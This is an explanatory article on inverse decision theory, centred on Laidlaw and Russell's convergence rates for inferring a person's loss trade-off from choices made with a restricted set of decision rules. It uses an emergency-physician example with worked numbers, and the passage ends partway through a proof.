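# How many imperfect choices are needed to learn a person's preferences: convergence rates when the chooser considers only some options

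## What is being inferred, and from what kind of choices?

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from their choices. Inverse decision theory is a small branch of it with unusually clean mathematics, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and infers how heavily that person weighs a wrong yes against a wrong no. The inference is fairly easy when the person decides as well as anyone could with the same information. But people often ignore part of the evidence or fall back on a few familiar rules. The question is then how many of these imperfect choices an observer needs to estimate their preferences well.

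The question matters for AI because developers often cannot write down what they want a system to do, so they infer it from human comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys this practice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) shows that if developers are wrong about which options a person was considering, the system can learn the opposite of that person's preference.

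*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack when records and test results leave the diagnosis uncertain. Treating a patient who is not having a heart attack is a false positive, and failing to treat one who is having a heart attack is a false negative. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, fewer than 10% of emergency patients with acute chest pain turn out to have acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), so caution exposes many people to invasive procedures they did not need. Yet the patients whom doctors miss die at nearly twice the rate of those they admit.

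Suppose an observer sees the same records as the doctor, notes her decisions, and can work out the posterior probability q(x) that the patient with record x is having a heart attack. If the doctor treats everyone at 25% or above and nobody at 15% or below, her decisions switch somewhere between those values. The switching point shows how many unnecessary treatments she would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, whether or not she could have stated that number herself.

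### One number for two kinds of mistake

The doctor's preference, in this narrow sense, is that trade-off. A loss function represents it by assigning a number to each combination of her decision and the truth, with higher numbers for worse combinations. Research on robots and other AI systems more often uses a reward function, which gives higher numbers to better outcomes. In the doctor's problem, the reward is the loss with its sign reversed.

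Two possible decisions and two possible truths give four losses, but only one number derived from them affects the choice. Suppose a doctor's loss is 0 for sending a healthy patient home, 1 for treating a real heart attack (the treatment is unpleasant even when it is right), 2 for treating a healthy patient and 9 for missing a heart attack. When the patient has a heart attack, the loss is at least 1 whatever the doctor does, so that unit cannot affect her choice. Only the extra loss from a wrong decision can affect it. This is 2 for a false positive and 8 for a false negative. Doubling both figures would not change her decisions either, so we can scale them to sum to 1, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The loss parameter c is the scaled loss for a false positive, and 1 − c is the scaled loss for a false negative. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any four losses reduce to a single c in this way, and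 that c lies strictly between 0 and 1 as long as a correct decision always has a lower loss than an incorrect one.

A doctor who uses all the evidence should also start treating at this same number, c. If a patient's probability of a heart attack is q, her expected loss is c(1 − q) if she treats and (1 − c)q if she does not. Treating is at least as good when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c. With c = 0.2, she should treat when the probability is 20% or higher.

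Medicine had this threshold long before anyone tried to infer preferences from it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. With B = 8 and H = 2, the threshold is again 0.2. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) uses the formula in reverse, inferring how a patient weighs the two possible errors from the threshold he chooses. A man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A man with a 50% threshold would regard the two as equally bad, which Vickers and colleagues think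 few men do.

Inferring a person's costs from their threshold is only safe if the threshold is the one the formula gives for those costs, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the classic model's thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

### Slips and blind spots

A similar problem arises with the chest-pain figures. Most emergency providers regard a miss rate below 1% as acceptable, but earlier studies suggest that they miss 2–4% of patients with acute coronary syndrome. They may weigh a missed case less heavily than they say, or they may weigh it as they say but misjudge some patients. An observer cannot tell which without some model of how doctors make mistakes.

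The usual model of imperfect choice is random error. In Boltzmann-rational choice, which Jeon and colleagues adopt, the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward, and a coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. With two options, only the difference in reward matters, and the model becomes the Bradley–Terry model used in ranking. The person picks the better option about 73% of the time when β times the difference is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. Errors of this kind average out over many choices. A doctor who wavers over borderline patients still treats more than half of those just above her threshold and fewer than half of those just below, so the threshold can be estimated from enough patients.

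Other errors do not average out over many choices. Suppose that the doctor, in a hectic department, checks only pulse and blood pressure and never looks at the electrocardiogram (ECG). A patient arrives with unremarkable pulse and blood pressure but an alarming ECG. His chance of a heart attack is 60% given the full record, but 15% given pulse and blood pressure alone. With c = 0.2, she sends him home, and she will do the same with the next hundred patients like him. An observer who believes she used the full record must conclude that her c is above 0.6, which would mean she minds an unnecessary treatment more than a missed heart attack, when in fact she minds the missed heart attack four times as much. An observer who knows she ignored the ECG uses the 15% figure and correctly concludes only that c is above 0.15.

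Laidlaw and Russell analyse this second, systematic kind of error. They define a decision rule as a function that assigns a yes or a no to every possible observation. The doctor considers only a restricted class of rules (a hypothesis class), which may leave out the best one, and chooses the rule in that class with the lowest expected loss for her c. The class might contain only rules that ignore the ECG, or only rules that give it too little weight. She applies her chosen rule without slips, so the same record always gets the same decision. Laidlaw and Russell defend this assumption by pointing out that nobody expects an emergency doctor to leave some obvious heart attacks untreated at random. Their defence is fair for obvious cases but less convincing for borderline ones, where the same doctor might well decide differently on two different nights, and a realistic model would probably need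 both kinds of error.

### Few options, or few rules

Saying that someone chose from a limited set can mean two different things. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a store stocks two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts in it. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her choice set, meaning the options the learner should assume she chose from, contained only the flashy pack, but the robot included both.

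Sometimes the learner can see the choice set, as when an experimenter shows a person two robot movements and asks which is better. Jeon and colleagues call such a set explicit. When a person demonstrates a task, the set is implicit. It consists of everything she might have done instead, and the learner has to guess what that includes.

The emergency doctor knows she can treat or not treat, but she considers only some of the possible rules for deciding which to do. Suppose the record contains just three yes-or-no signs: fast pulse, low blood pressure and abnormal ECG. These signs distinguish eight kinds of patient, and a rule gives each kind a yes or a no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A doctor who ignores the ECG cannot separate patients who differ only in that sign, which leaves her with four kinds of patient and 2⁴ = 16 rules.

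The two situations are formally similar. Laidlaw and Russell note that a restricted class can be regarded as a restricted choice set whose options are whole decision rules. But an observer learns less from the shopper, whose single purchase doesn't show that she overlooked the other pack. The doctor chooses a rule once and bases every later decision on it, so a long run of decisions provides many observations of one choice. With enough of them, an observer may be able to tell which evidence the doctor uses as well as what she cares about.

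### From a region of losses to a count of decisions

Inverse decision theory began in cancer screening. Swartz, Cox and colleagues proposed it in a 2004 conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*. Kalatu Davies, a member of the group, wrote a doctoral thesis on it at Rice University in 2005, and Swartz, Cox and colleagues published it in a statistics journal in 2006 as *Inverse decision theory*, with an application to precancerous lesions of the cervix. Decision theory can recommend a treatment only once someone has specified the losses, and doctors find it hard to put patients' outcomes and economic costs on one scale. The group therefore started with a widely accepted treatment strategy and looked for the region of losses in which that strategy would be the best one.

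That approach starts from a complete written strategy, so it does not address how many decisions an observer must watch. Laidlaw and Russell, who credit Davies and Swartz and colleagues with the framework, note that the earlier work contains no statistical analysis and does not consider people who decide suboptimally. Their 2021 paper adds the analysis and covers suboptimal decisions. The observer in their paper sees only a sample of m decisions, on independent cases, and must estimate c from them. The observer also knows how the records and the true diagnoses are distributed, and hence knows q(x), which is a large advantage.

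To define how many decisions are enough, Laidlaw and Russell use the standard from "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The tolerance ε is the largest error in c that the observer will accept, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding that error because the sample was unlucky. If the true c is 0.2 and both parameters are 0.05, the estimate must fall between 0.15 and 0.25 in at least 95 of every 100 repetitions. Valiant's framework usually applies the tolerance to wrong predictions, but Laidlaw and Russell apply it to c itself. They do this partly so that a doctor's trade-off can be compared with official guidelines, and partly because a model that perfectly predicted a doctor who ignores ECGs would ignore them too. Someone who knows her c can look for a rule that serves her aims better than her own does.

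The sample complexity is the number of decisions m that suffices for a given ε and δ. The convergence rate describes the same relation in terms of how fast the error shrinks as m grows. An upper bound on the sample complexity guarantees that some method succeeds with that many decisions. A lower bound shows that no method can succeed with fewer on the hardest problem of the kind under study. When the two bounds agree up to a constant factor, the rate is tight, or minimax optimal. An upper bound alone doesn't show that the problem requires that many decisions, because a better method or a sharper proof might lower it.

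A convergence rate makes sense only if c is identifiable, which means that unlimited data would reveal it exactly. That is not always the case. If every patient arrived with a conclusive test, a doctor with c = 0.1 and a doctor with c = 0.9 would make identical decisions, and we could not tell them apart however many decisions we observed.

An observer who does not know which rules the doctor considers must search a larger collection of candidates. The VC dimension, d, measures how rich that collection is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "treat if the pulse is above b" can label any single patient either way. But given two patients with different pulses, no such rule treats the one with the slower pulse and sends the other home, so d = 1. The 256 rules on three signs can label all eight kinds of patient in every possible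 way, so d = 8. For the 16 rules that ignore the ECG, d = 4. Richer collections fit more patterns of decisions by accident, so an observer generally needs more data to rule out the accidental fits.

For people with a restricted class, Laidlaw and Russell show that the error shrinks like 1/m, where m is the number of decisions, if the observer knows the class. If the observer doesn't know it, they guarantee only a rate of about 1/√m. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many decisions when the class is known and a hundred times as many when it isn't. The table sets every constant to 1 to show only the effect of the rate; the real constants depend on the problem and can be large.

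| Error in c | Decisions needed at 1/m | Decisions needed at 1/√m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

On these figures, an emergency department that makes twenty such decisions a day would need five days to estimate c to within 0.01 at the faster rate and about sixteen months at the slower one.

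## How many choices are needed when we know which rules the person considers?

Each decision the doctor makes rules out some values of her loss parameter c. If she treats a patient with a 13% risk of a heart attack and sends home one with a 7% risk, her threshold must be above 7% and no higher than 13%. The 1/m rate comes from this process of elimination. The proof takes only a few lines for a doctor who uses all the evidence, and it works almost unchanged for a doctor who considers only some rules, as long as the observer knows which ones.

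### From four losses to one threshold

Laidlaw and Russell describe a case by two random quantities. X is what the doctor observes, and Y is the truth, which equals 1 if treating is the right decision and 0 if it is not. Each combination of decision and truth has its own loss:

| | No heart attack (Y = 0) | Heart attack (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | C₀₀ | C₀₁ |
| Treat | C₁₀ | C₁₁ |

Only the extra loss from a wrong decision affects the doctor's choices. That is C₁₀ − C₀₀ for a false positive and C₀₁ − C₁₁ for a false negative, so in this notation Laidlaw and Russell's Lemma 3.1 gives the loss parameter as

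c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / [(C₁₀ − C₀₀) + (C₀₁ − C₁₁)]

The overall size of the losses does not affect the decisions, so an observer cannot infer it from them alone. For the same reason, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, report only the ratio of the losses when they infer how language models weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. They ask a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, ask it separately for a recommendation, and look for the ratio that best explains the recommendations.

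After the reduction, the expected loss of a decision rule h is

R_c(h) = c × P(h says yes and Y = 0) + (1 − c) × P(h says no and Y = 1)

A doctor who can use any rule can decide each record separately, so the threshold rule of answering yes when q(x) ≥ c minimises R_c (Laidlaw and Russell, Lemma 4.1).

If a doctor thinks missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as giving a needless treatment, then c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and she treats anyone with a risk of 10% or more. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to judge the decisions of language models. It also tests what the models do when the prompt leaves out how bad one of the two errors is. The models should then decline to decide, because the threshold depends on both.

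### Trapping c between two patients

Suppose the doctor with c = 0.1 has treated the patient at 13% risk and sent home the patient at 7%. The observer knows that c is above 0.07 and no higher than 0.13. Three more patients arrive with risks of 2%, 31% and 55%. She sends the first home and treats the other two. The observer learns nothing from this, because she would have made the same decisions with any c in that range. A patient at 9% would have helped, since sending him home would have narrowed the range to between 0.09 and 0.13.

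Any estimate ĉ inside the remaining range agrees with everything the observer has seen. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.2 gives the number of decisions after which every such estimate is probably close to the truth. It depends on how many patients have risks near the threshold. Let p_c be a positive number such that

- the probability that q(X) lies just above c, between c and c + ε, is at least p_c ε, and
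- the probability that q(X) lies just below c, between c − ε and c, is at least p_c ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any ĉ that agrees with all the observed decisions is within ε of c, provided that

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

where log is the natural logarithm.

This follows from the two narrow bands of risk in the definition. If an observed patient falls in the upper band, the doctor treats that patient, and an estimate that agrees with her decision cannot be above c + ε. If one falls in the lower band, she sends that patient home, and the estimate cannot be below c − ε. The estimate can therefore be wrong by more than ε only if one of the bands is still empty after m patients. A single patient misses the upper band with probability at most 1 − p_c ε, so all m patients miss it with probability at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−p_c ε m). The same bound holds for the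 lower band. If m satisfies the formula, each of these probabilities is at most δ/2, so the chance that either band is empty is at most δ.

When patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c = 1. With δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 74 decisions for an error of at most 0.05 and 369 for an error of at most 0.01. The smaller error may well be worth the extra decisions. If the estimate of c is 0.1, an error of up to 0.05 in either direction means the doctor could think a missed heart attack is anywhere from about 6 to 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. An error of up to 0.01 narrows the range to about 8 to 10 times.

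The observer can expect at least m p_c ε patients in each band, and for δ = 0.05 this product has to reach 3.7. Halving ε halves the width of the bands, so it takes twice as many patients to expect 3.7 in each. Cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 0.5% has a smaller effect, raising the requirement only from 74 decisions to 120.

This also explains why the error shrinks like 1/m, when errors in statistics more often shrink like 1/√m. An opinion poll has an error of order 1/√m because it averages many answers that vary at random. The error in estimating the doctor's threshold depends only on the nearest patient on each side of it, and the gaps between m randomly scattered points shrink like 1/m. With 74 patients drawn uniformly at random, the nearest one on each side is on average about 0.013 from the threshold. The theorem's figure of 0.05 is larger because it allows for unlucky samples.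 Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound of the same order, so a better estimate could improve only the constant.

Elimination is fast, but a single careless choice can make it fail. If the doctor absent-mindedly sends home a patient at 60%, no value of c is consistent with both that decision and her decision to treat the patient at 13%. The theorem assumes that she never makes such a mistake.

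### How much depends on the patients

The constant p_c can matter more than the rate. Emergency patients with chest pain have unevenly spread risks, since fewer than one in ten has acute coronary syndrome. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of patients with a risk above r is (1 − r)⁹, which makes the average risk 10%. About 24% of patients then have a risk between 5% and 10%, and about 16% have a risk between 10% and 15%. For a doctor with c = 0.1, the theorem requires only 24 decisions to get within 0.05, about a third of the number for evenly spread risks. For a doctor with c = 0.5, it requires nearly 3,100, because only about one patient in 840 has a risk between 50% and 55%. At twenty decisions a day, the observer would need just over a day for the first doctor and five months for the second.

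An observer does not know c in advance, so he cannot look up the right p_c, but he knows the distribution of risks and can calculate how many decisions he would need for each value of c he considers plausible. Once he has seen the decisions, he no longer needs the formula. If the model is right, c lies between the highest risk at which the doctor sent someone home and the lowest risk at which she treated someone, and his error cannot exceed the width of that range.

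When no patients have risks near the threshold, p_c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Laidlaw and Russell's Corollary 4.12 covers the extreme case of conclusive evidence, where q(x) is always 0 or 1. Doctors with c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 then make identical decisions, so any estimation method gives the same answers for both. No answer is within 0.05 of both 0.1 and 0.9, so the estimate is wrong at least half the time for at least one of the doctors, however many decisions we observe.

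Like conclusive evidence, gaps in patients' risk levels can prevent an observer from learning c. Suppose that, based on the records, every patient's risk is either below 5% or above 40%. Many of these cases are quite uncertain, but a doctor with c = 0.1 and a doctor with c = 0.3 would still make the same decision for every patient. To recover any c between 0 and 1, an observer needs patients at every level of risk.

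Laidlaw and Russell conclude that uncertainty, contrary to intuition, makes preferences easier to learn. This holds only for the doctor's uncertainty about the patient, which the observer shares and can measure. An observer who is unsure what the doctor knew cannot calculate q(x), so he cannot tell which values of c a decision rules out.

### When the doctor considers only some rules

Now suppose the doctor considers only the rules in a restricted class H and chooses the one with the lowest R_c, which we call h_c. She can no longer decide each record separately. If every rule in H ignores the ECG, for instance, she has to treat any two patients who differ only in their ECGs the same way, so comparing q(x) with c no longer predicts her decisions. Laidlaw and Russell replace q(x) with a different number that does predict them.

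Most rules in the class usually turn out to be irrelevant. Take the doctor who checks only for a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and suppose that the risk of a heart attack is 3% for patients with neither sign, 8% for those with a fast pulse only, 15% for those with low blood pressure only and 40% for those with both. There are 16 rules that use these two signs. One of them treats the patients with a fast pulse only and sends everyone else home, which makes no sense for any c, since it turns away the patients at greatest risk. Just five rules are ever the best choice:

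| Value of c | Patients the doctor treats |
|---|---|
| up to 0.03 | everyone |
| 0.03 to 0.08 | everyone with at least one sign |
| 0.08 to 0.15 | everyone with low blood pressure |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | only those with both signs |
| above 0.40 | nobody |

Laidlaw and Russell call the rules that are best for some value of c the optimal subset of the class. They require this subset to be monotone, which means that for any two rules in it, every case that gets a yes under one also gets a yes under the other. The five rules in the table meet this condition, because the patients treated under each rule are also treated under the one above it. The full set of 16 does not, but this doesn't matter because the doctor never uses the other eleven.

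Monotonicity ensures that each patient has a single switching point. To see this, take two values of the loss parameter, c and a larger c′, and let h and h′ be the rules the doctor would choose under each. Under c, the expected loss of h is no higher than that of h′. Under c′, the expected loss of h′ is no higher than that of h. If we add these two inequalities and cancel the common terms, we get

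P(h′ says yes) ≤ P(h says yes)

So a doctor who minds false positives more never treats a larger share of patients. Since one of the two rules must treat every patient the other treats, the patients she treats under h′ are among those she would treat under h, except in cases with zero probability. As c rises from 0 to 1, the decision about a given patient can change from treating to not treating, but never back.

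The value of c at which the decision changes is the *induced posterior probability* of that patient, q_H(x). Laidlaw and Russell define it both as the upper limit of the values of c for which the doctor says yes to x and as the lower limit of the values for which she says no, and their Lemma 4.5 shows that these are equal. So she says yes when q_H(x) is above c and no when it is below, just as an unrestricted doctor does with q(x). When q_H(x) equals c, either decision may be optimal.

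For the doctor who checks two signs, the induced posterior is the risk given those signs, which is 3%, 8%, 15% or 40%. Laidlaw and Russell show that whenever the restriction consists of ignoring some of the evidence, the induced posterior is the probability that "yes" is correct given the evidence the person does use. This probability can be very different from q(x).

Other restrictions can produce an induced posterior too. Suppose a doctor adds up points for age, symptoms and test results using weights that give the ECG too little influence, and considers only rules of the form "treat if the score is at least b". Any patient treated under a high cut-off is also treated under a low one, so the rules are monotone. If the risk of a heart attack rises with the score, q_H(x) is the share of patients with the same score as x who are having a heart attack. The doctor only has to choose the best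 cut-off for her c, and need not know that share or believe anything about it.

Some classes fail the condition. For example, a hypothetical doctor considers only two rules, "treat if the pulse is fast" and "treat if the ECG is abnormal". The pulse rule gives a false positive in 30% of patients and misses a heart attack in 2%, while the ECG rule gives a false positive in 10% and misses a heart attack in 5%. She prefers the pulse rule if c is below about 0.13 and the ECG rule if it is above. A patient with an abnormal ECG and a normal pulse therefore goes untreated when c is low and is treated when c is high, the reverse of the usual order. An observer could still learn which side of 0.13 her c lies on, but q_H does not exist and the theorem for restricted classes does not apply.

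### The same formula for a known restriction

Once every case has an induced posterior, the earlier proof goes through with q_H in place of q. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.7 says that if the optimal subset is monotone and the observer knows the class, it is enough to watch

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c now measures how often q_H(X), rather than q(X), falls just above and just below c. One patient in each band again traps the estimate.

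The restriction therefore leaves the rate at 1/m. The doctor can make poor decisions about a large share of her patients, and the observer will still recover her exact trade-off in the limit by comparing her decisions with the best she could have made using the rules she considered. To do this, he has to know the distribution of records and diagnoses, and know the class of rules in enough detail to calculate q_H.

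The formula is the same, but its constant can change a great deal, and the observer may never learn c exactly. For example, if the doctor who checks two signs has a c of 0.1, she sends home the patients at 3% and 8% and treats those at 15% and 40%. After seeing her decide about one patient of each kind, the observer knows that c is between 0.08 and 0.15. He can't narrow this range further, because no patient has an induced posterior inside it. A doctor who ignored the records completely would reveal even less, because every patient would have an induced posterior equal to the average risk, and she would treat either all of them or none.

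### A person who sees one of two features

Restricting the rules a person considers can also reduce the number of choices needed to learn their preferences, as in this invented example (not from Laidlaw and Russell). Each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that "yes" is correct is their average, q = (x₁ + x₂)/2. The person sees x₁ but knows only the distribution of x₂.

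On average x₂ is 1/2, so the induced posterior is

q_H = (x₁ + 1/2)/2 = x₁/2 + 1/4

As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, q_H = x₁/2 + 1/4 goes from 1/4 to 3/4. It is evenly distributed over that range, which has length 1/2, so its density there is 2. If the person's c is 0.4, she says yes when q_H is at least 0.4, that is, when x₁ is at least 0.3.

With p_c = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 3.69/(2 × 0.05), or 37 decisions. Someone with the same c who used both features would compare q itself with 0.4. Because q is the average of two independent, evenly distributed numbers, it falls near the middle more often than near the ends, and its density below 1/2 is 4q. The band from 0.35 to 0.40 therefore contains 7.5% of cases, and the band from 0.40 to 0.45 contains 8.5%. The band with fewer cases determines the requirement, which is 3.69/0.075, or 50 decisions.

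The observer thus learns more quickly from the person who decides less well. That person disagrees with the fully informed one in 23% of cases, but because she does not know x₂, every case seems closer to the middle to her, and more cases fall near her threshold. The disadvantage appears at extreme values of c, as the following figures show (again with ε = δ = 0.05).

| True c | Decisions needed if the person uses both features | Decisions needed if she sees only x₁ |
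|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 68 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 106 | no number is enough |

Two people who see only x₁, one with c = 0.2 and the other with c = 0.02, both always say yes, because the induced posterior is never below 1/4. An observer who knows they see only x₁ can conclude that c is no higher than about 1/4, but cannot tell them apart, even though the first thinks a false negative is 4 times as bad as a false positive and the second thinks it is 49 times as bad. Similarly, everyone with c above 3/4 always says no.

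### What happens if the observer overlooks the restriction

Suppose an observer watches the person with c = 0.4 but believes she uses both features. He sees her say yes to a case with x₁ = 0.35 and x₂ = 0.05, and no to a case with x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.95. He calculates a probability of 0.20 for the first case and 0.60 for the second. The yes then implies that c is at most 0.20 and the no implies that it is above 0.60, so no value of c fits both decisions. An observer who knows she sees only x₁ calculates induced posteriors of 0.425 and 0.375 instead, so the same two decisions place c between those numbers.

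Contradictions like this accumulate quickly. If we pick one case at random from those she accepts and one from those she rejects, the accepted case has the lower q 15% of the time. Among 37 decisions there are about 280 such pairs on average, and in about 40 of them the two decisions contradict each other.

The observer might decide that she is merely careless and look for the threshold on q that fits most of her decisions. With unlimited data, he would settle on 0.3, which fits only 79% of them. Her c is 0.4, so more data would only make him more confident in the wrong answer.

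Researchers who infer preferences from real choices often fit a model with random errors. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this approach to estimate the costs implicit in language models' medical diagnoses. Because the same choice can fit different losses if the chooser's beliefs are different, they ask each language model for its own probability of disease instead of assuming that it holds the correct one. They then check what percentage of the model's decisions match the recovered costs. This check would have warned the observer in the example that something was wrong. But a score of 79% could just as easily come from random slips as from a person who ignores x₂, and these call for different corrections.

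A similar problem may explain a puzzling result in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues. They compared published decisions by ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, with probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model on which the service reportedly ran. The service caught only about 48% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of the other patients. A heavy weight on avoiding unnecessary referrals would explain much of this, but not all, because GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied that referring every patient above a single threshold could have caught more emergencies at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may have weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals inconsistently. It may instead have weighed them consistently but failed to use some of the evidence, which would produce the same kind of shortfall. The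 study's comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, partly because the researchers could not reproduce the service's exact configuration.

An observer can also go wrong without seeing any contradiction in the person's choices. In the earlier example, the person with c = 0.2 sees only x₁ and always says yes. An observer who thinks she uses both features finds her choices consistent. Each time she accepts a case with a lower q than any before, he lowers his estimate of c. After 100 decisions, the lowest q she has accepted is typically about 0.06, so he concludes that she considers a false negative at least 15 times as bad as a false positive, when she actually considers it 4 times as bad. His estimate falls further below her true c as he watches more decisions.

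## How many are needed when we do not know which rules the person considers?

The observers who went wrong in these examples were sure they knew which features the person used. A more careful observer would consider several possibilities and use the decisions to choose among them. He then has two unknowns, c and the person's way of reading the evidence, and different combinations of the two might produce the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that he can still recover c if the possible classes meet one further condition, but the number of decisions their proof requires grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

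### Two families of restrictions

*The power of simplicity*, an article on simple decision rules, describes a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed to be there. One attempted remedy used a chart of some 50 probabilities, a pocket calculator and logistic regression to work out each patient's risk. Doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand, so two researchers replaced it with a decision tree with three questions, including whether the ECG shows a certain anomaly and whether chest pain is the chief complaint.

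An observer who had only the patients' records and destinations would not know whether the doctors were using the calculator, the tree or something else. Laidlaw and Russell represent this kind of ignorance with a family of restricted classes. The person picks the best rule for her c within one class, and the observer knows the family but not the class. They consider two families:

- **An unknown subset of features.** The record contains n features. For each subset S of them, the class H_S contains every rule that depends only on the features in S. A doctor who looks only at the answers to the tree's three questions has a class of this kind.
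- **An unknown weighting of features.** For each list of weights w, the class H_w contains the rules "yes if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ b" for every cut-off b. The calculator fits here, because the risk in a logistic regression rises with a weighted sum of the patient's details. The weights stay fixed, and the doctor chooses the cut-off to suit her c.

With the first family, the observer can test each subset of features in turn. He calculates every patient's risk given those features (the induced posterior) and keeps the subset only if every treated patient has a higher risk than every patient sent home.

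Several subsets may pass this test, and the observer cannot tell which is right. This is acceptable as long as they all give nearly the same c.

### The same decisions from different preferences

If we do not know which rules the person considers, even an unlimited number of choices may not be enough to learn their preferences. In Laidlaw and Russell's Lemma D.3, a person with c = 2/5 who uses one feature makes exactly the same decisions as a person with c = 3/5 who uses another. The first thinks a false negative is one and a half times as bad as a false positive, and the second thinks the reverse.

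An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of all cases belong to group A and half to group B. The table gives the probability that "yes" is correct for someone who sees only one of the two features. In each group these probabilities are spread evenly over the range shown.

| | Judged from feature 1 | Judged from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Group B | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

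(To complete the example, let the two features be independent within each group. The probability given both features is then the sum of the two separate probabilities minus the group's average, which is 0.65 in group A and 0.35 in group B.)

Someone who uses feature 1 and has c = 0.4 says yes to everyone in group A and no to everyone in group B. So does someone who uses feature 2 and has c = 0.6. Any estimate of c will therefore be wrong by at least 0.1 for one of these two people, however many decisions we observe.

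Both people have plenty of cases near their thresholds. The density p_c is 1 for each, so an observer who knew which feature the person used would need only 74 decisions to get within 0.05. An observer who does not know the feature cannot tell which cases are marginal. A person's c equals the probability that "yes" is correct among the cases she only just accepts, so we cannot work out c without knowing which cases those are. If the first person came to mind false positives slightly more, she would start by refusing the cases in group A that look worst on feature 1, where the probability that "yes" is correct is about 0.40. The second person would start with a mostly different set, the cases in group A that look worst on feature 2, where that probability is about 0.60.

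### Minimum disagreement

Laidlaw and Russell rule out such coincidences with a condition on the family. It uses the *minimum disagreement* between a rule h and a class H (their Definition 4.8), which measures how well the class can imitate the rule:

MD(h, H) = the smallest value of P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) for any rule h′ in H

(strictly, the infimum, in case no single rule attains it).

Now take two classes from the family, the person's own class H and a rival class H̃. Let h_c be the best rule in H for the loss parameter c, and let opt(H̃) be the optimal subset of the rival class, meaning the rules in it that are best for some value of the loss parameter. The family is *α-MD-smooth* (Definition 4.9) if, for every such pair of classes and any two values c and c′,

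MD(h_c′, opt(H̃)) ≤ (1 + α|c′ − c|) × MD(h_c, opt(H̃))

If a rival class closely matches the person's rule at one value of c, it matches her rules at nearby values almost as closely. With α = 10, a change of 0.01 in c increases the minimum disagreement by at most 10%.

The example with two groups fails this condition for every α. At c = 0.4, a rule based on feature 2 always matches the first person's choices, so the minimum disagreement is zero. If her c were 0.45, she would refuse a tenth of group A, which is 5% of all cases, and every rule based on feature 2 would disagree with her in at least 5% of cases. The condition would then require 0.05 to be at most a multiple of zero, which is impossible.

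Perfect imitation does no harm if it holds at every value of c. Suppose a patient's record lists weight in both pounds and kilograms. Two doctors with the same c make the same decisions even if one uses pounds and the other uses kilograms. The observer can never tell which figure the doctor uses, but the estimate is the same either way. The condition allows this because the minimum disagreement is zero on both sides of the inequality.

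Because the observer knows how the records and the correct answers are distributed, he can check the condition before he sees a single decision.

### The number of decisions required

Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.10 assumes that the family is α-MD-smooth and that each class has a monotone optimal subset. The density p_c is for the person's true class, and the VC dimension d measures the richness of the candidate rules from all the classes combined.

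The observer looks for any class and any value ĉ whose best rule agrees with every decision he has seen. With probability at least 1 − δ, his ĉ is within ε of the person's c if the number of decisions m is at least of order

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

up to logarithmic factors. When the observer knows the class, the requirement is log(2/δ)/(p_c ε), which contains neither d nor the square.

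In the first bracket, the α/ε term is larger than the 1/ε² term when the tolerance ε is above 1/α, and smaller when ε is below 1/α. If α is 10, then for any tolerance below 0.1 the number of choices needed grows mainly with 1/ε², which gives the 1/√m rate.

### Where the square comes from

A simplified version of the proof shows where the square comes from. Suppose the doctor's true class is H and she uses the rule h_c. The observer has settled on a class Ĥ, which may be wrong, and a value ĉ. The best rule in Ĥ for ĉ, which we call ĥ, agrees with all m decisions. We want to show that ĉ cannot be much higher than c. A symmetric argument shows that it cannot be much lower.

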